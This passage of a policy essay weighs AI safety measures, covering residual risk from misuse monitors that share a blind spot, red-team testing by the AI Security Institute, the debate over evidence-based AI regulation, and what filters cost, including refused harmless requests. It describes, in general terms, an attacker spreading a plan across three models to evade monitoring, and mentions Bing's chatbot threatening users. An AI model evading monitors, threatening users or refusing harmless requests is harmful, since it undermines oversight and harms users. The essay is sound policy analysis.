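The product has become twice as safe if the incidents arise in ordinary conversations, but more dangerous if they come from agents that act on their own. Anthropic could calculate a meaningful rate for its first three cybersecurity incidents, about 4 test runs in 100,000, because it knew how many tests it had run. Current reporting duties would be much more informative if developers also had to report the relevant exposure, such as the number of test runs.

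### Estimating the risk that remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains when the safeguards are in place. Analysts estimate it by multiplying the steps that lead to a disaster. For rare attacks, a simple version is

yearly risk = attempts per year × chance that no safeguard stops an attempt × chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds.

In a hypothetical case, an attacker divides his work among three developers' models so that no single conversation reveals his plan. Each developer's monitoring misses such plans 10% of the time, and a report from any one developer would lead to his arrest. In this example, one such attempt occurs every two years, an unstopped attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, and a successful one causes a loss of $100 billion.

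If the three monitors fail independently, all of them miss him 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But suppose the developers trained their monitors on the same examples, and 5% of plans are of a kind that none of the monitors can recognise. Each monitor misses another 5% or so through its own mistakes, so it still misses 10% in total.

| Assumption | All three miss him | Yearly chance of an attack | Expected yearly loss |
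|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.1% | 0.005% | $5 million |
| Shared flaw | 5% | 0.25% | $250 million |

The shared flaw makes the risk 50 times as high, although testing each monitor separately would give the same result in both cases. Adding a fourth developer whose monitor has the same flaw would barely help. If one of the three switched to an equally good monitor without the flaw, the chance that all three miss him would fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

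Testers can check whether the monitors fail independently by giving the same 1,000 disguised plans to all three. If they do, about one plan should get past them all, compared with about 50 if they share the flaw. Developers would have to cooperate on this test, because no company can discover the overlap from its own tests.

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If the attacker needs only one of the three monitors to miss him, his chance of success is 27% when the monitors fail independently and 19% when they have the shared flaw. A common filter was sometimes safer in the earlier comparison of ten services for the same reason.

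The greatest danger of such models is that they turn guesses into precise results. Nobody knows whether there will be one serious attempt every two years or one every twenty, and the expected loss with the shared flaw would be $250 million a year at the higher rate but $25 million at the lower. The model is more useful for comparing measures, because replacing one monitor cuts the risk by about nine-tenths at either rate.

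### Testing each link in a claimed chain

The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for government programmes whose effects nobody could isolate with an experiment. An evaluator writes down how the programme is supposed to work, looks for evidence of each step, and considers what else could explain the result. If the steps happened and other explanations are weak, the evaluator can reasonably conclude that the programme contributed to the result.

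The AI Security Institute's testing is a good candidate for a shared safety measure, since developers across the industry can learn from it. The claim that its tests make the public safer depends on a chain of at least five links.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tests reveal real flaws | Strong: the Institute defeated every system it tested |
| Developers learn of the flaws and repair them | Moderate: Davies says that they try to fix them and report back |
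| Repaired systems are harder to defeat | Moderate: some newer systems take hours instead of minutes |
| People with serious plans give up or fail as a result | Very weak: nobody has published good data on such people |
| They can't get equivalent help elsewhere | Mostly unfavourable: some leading models remain cheap to defeat |

The third link also has a rival explanation. The AI Security Institute attributes differences in protection mostly to the effort and money that companies put into it, and some companies might have put in as much without the institute's tests. Evidence that a company made a specific repair after a specific warning would help to settle this. The fourth link is the least understood. Narayanan and Kapoor describe "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how people who want to do harm use AI.

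Contribution analysis can mislead because the early links are the easiest to confirm. An organisation can collect hundreds of pages on tests and repairs, and readers may not notice that it has almost nothing on the last two links. A chain of plausible links can also be improbable as a whole. If each of five links independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 33%. Even when they all hold, the method doesn't estimate how much harm the programme prevented. It is mainly useful for showing where more research would help, which here means studying attackers rather than running more tests of the same kind.

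### How much evidence is enough

People who agree about this evidence may still disagree about whether it justifies a costly measure. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

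Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a standard favours risks that are easy to measure and have happened before. Engineers neglected warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, partly because it had already flown nine successful missions. Companies also decide what outsiders can learn. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite standard legal advice that companies should avoid putting dangers in writing.

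Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two types. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, and require them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules.

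This is a persuasive answer to anyone who would wait for evidence when companies have no duty to collect it. Casper and colleagues' comparison with the tobacco industry, which called for more research to delay regulation, is less persuasive, because a demand for evidence can be reasonable even when it suits the person making it. The comparison is still a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, and Casper and colleagues point out that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the 2024 article did not disclose.

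They also dismiss the burden of process rules too quickly. They argue that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, but that doesn't help a small company that has made no such promise. Registering a model costs little, but an independent audit can cost a small firm a large share of its revenue.

The two groups agree on more than this exchange suggests. In 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group recommended that governments encourage testing before release, protect independent researchers and require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also suggested agreeing in advance which evidence would trigger which policy, so that people who expect different results can still support the same plan. The groups still disagree, mainly about substantive rules. Casper and colleagues think weak evidence need not rule out even these, while Bommasani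 and his co-authors would require more evidence.

Narayanan, one of Bommasani's co-authors, and Kapoor take a third position in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject basing policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game, but forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither past cases nor set rules to work from. Their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

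Narayanan and Kapoor would instead make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and build resilience, society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They favour measures that help whichever view of AI proves correct, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. For example, restricting access to dangerous biological materials hinders an attacker whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook.

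Their objection to precise probabilities is sound, and it applies to the yearly risks in the residual-risk example above. But resilience also costs money. A government that can afford either better disease surveillance or more testing of AI models, but not both, has to judge which will reduce harm more, even if it never writes down a probability.

### What a measure must achieve to be worth its cost

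A government can make that judgement without estimating the whole risk. It can calculate how much a measure would have to reduce the risk and then ask whether a reduction of that size is believable. If the measure costs C and the disaster would cost L, the measure pays when it cuts the probability by more than C ÷ L. For a measure that costs $300 million a year and a disaster that would cost $100 billion, the threshold is

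$300 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.3 percentage points a year.

An assessment of a measure has to count its other drawbacks as well as what developers spend on it. Filters, for example, will refuse some harmless requests, and compliance may be expensive for small firms.

| Cost | Hypothetical basis | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the filters | Developers' budgets | $300 million |
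| Wrongly refused requests | 100 million refusals that cost users $1 each | $100 million |
| Compliance by small firms | 50 firms that spend $2 million each | $100 million |
| Total | | $500 million |

The threshold is now 0.5 points instead of 0.3. The $1 average also hides large differences. Most people lose a minute rewording a question, but a vaccine researcher may lose weeks. If some small firms leave the market, customers may pay more, and more products will share the weaknesses of the same few models, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn.

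Side benefits lower the threshold. If the same filters prevent $200 million of ordinary fraud a year, the net cost returns to $300 million. Fraud is common enough that this benefit can be measured directly. A government might also accept a measure that falls somewhat short of the threshold, because a loss of $100 billion in one year is harder to bear than the same sum spread over centuries.

The novice trial gives some idea of whether a cut of 0.5 points is believable. Assume that the yearly chance of a biological attack by novices would be 1% if every model were unprotected, that all of these novices would use a model, and that the trial's estimate for a typical task applies to a whole attack. Perfect guardrails would then cut the chance by 0.3 points at the central estimate of 1.42, which is less than the 0.5 needed, and by 0.62 points at the top of the interval. If the chance were 5% instead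 of 1%, the cut would exceed 0.5 points at the central estimate too.

When the answer depends heavily on uncertain figures, better evidence can be worth a lot. A larger trial with current models and a group that used guardrails would be cheap at $20 million if it could prevent a mistaken decision about spending $500 million a year. The same arithmetic supports inexpensive process rules. A reporting duty that costs $5 million a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by only 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000.
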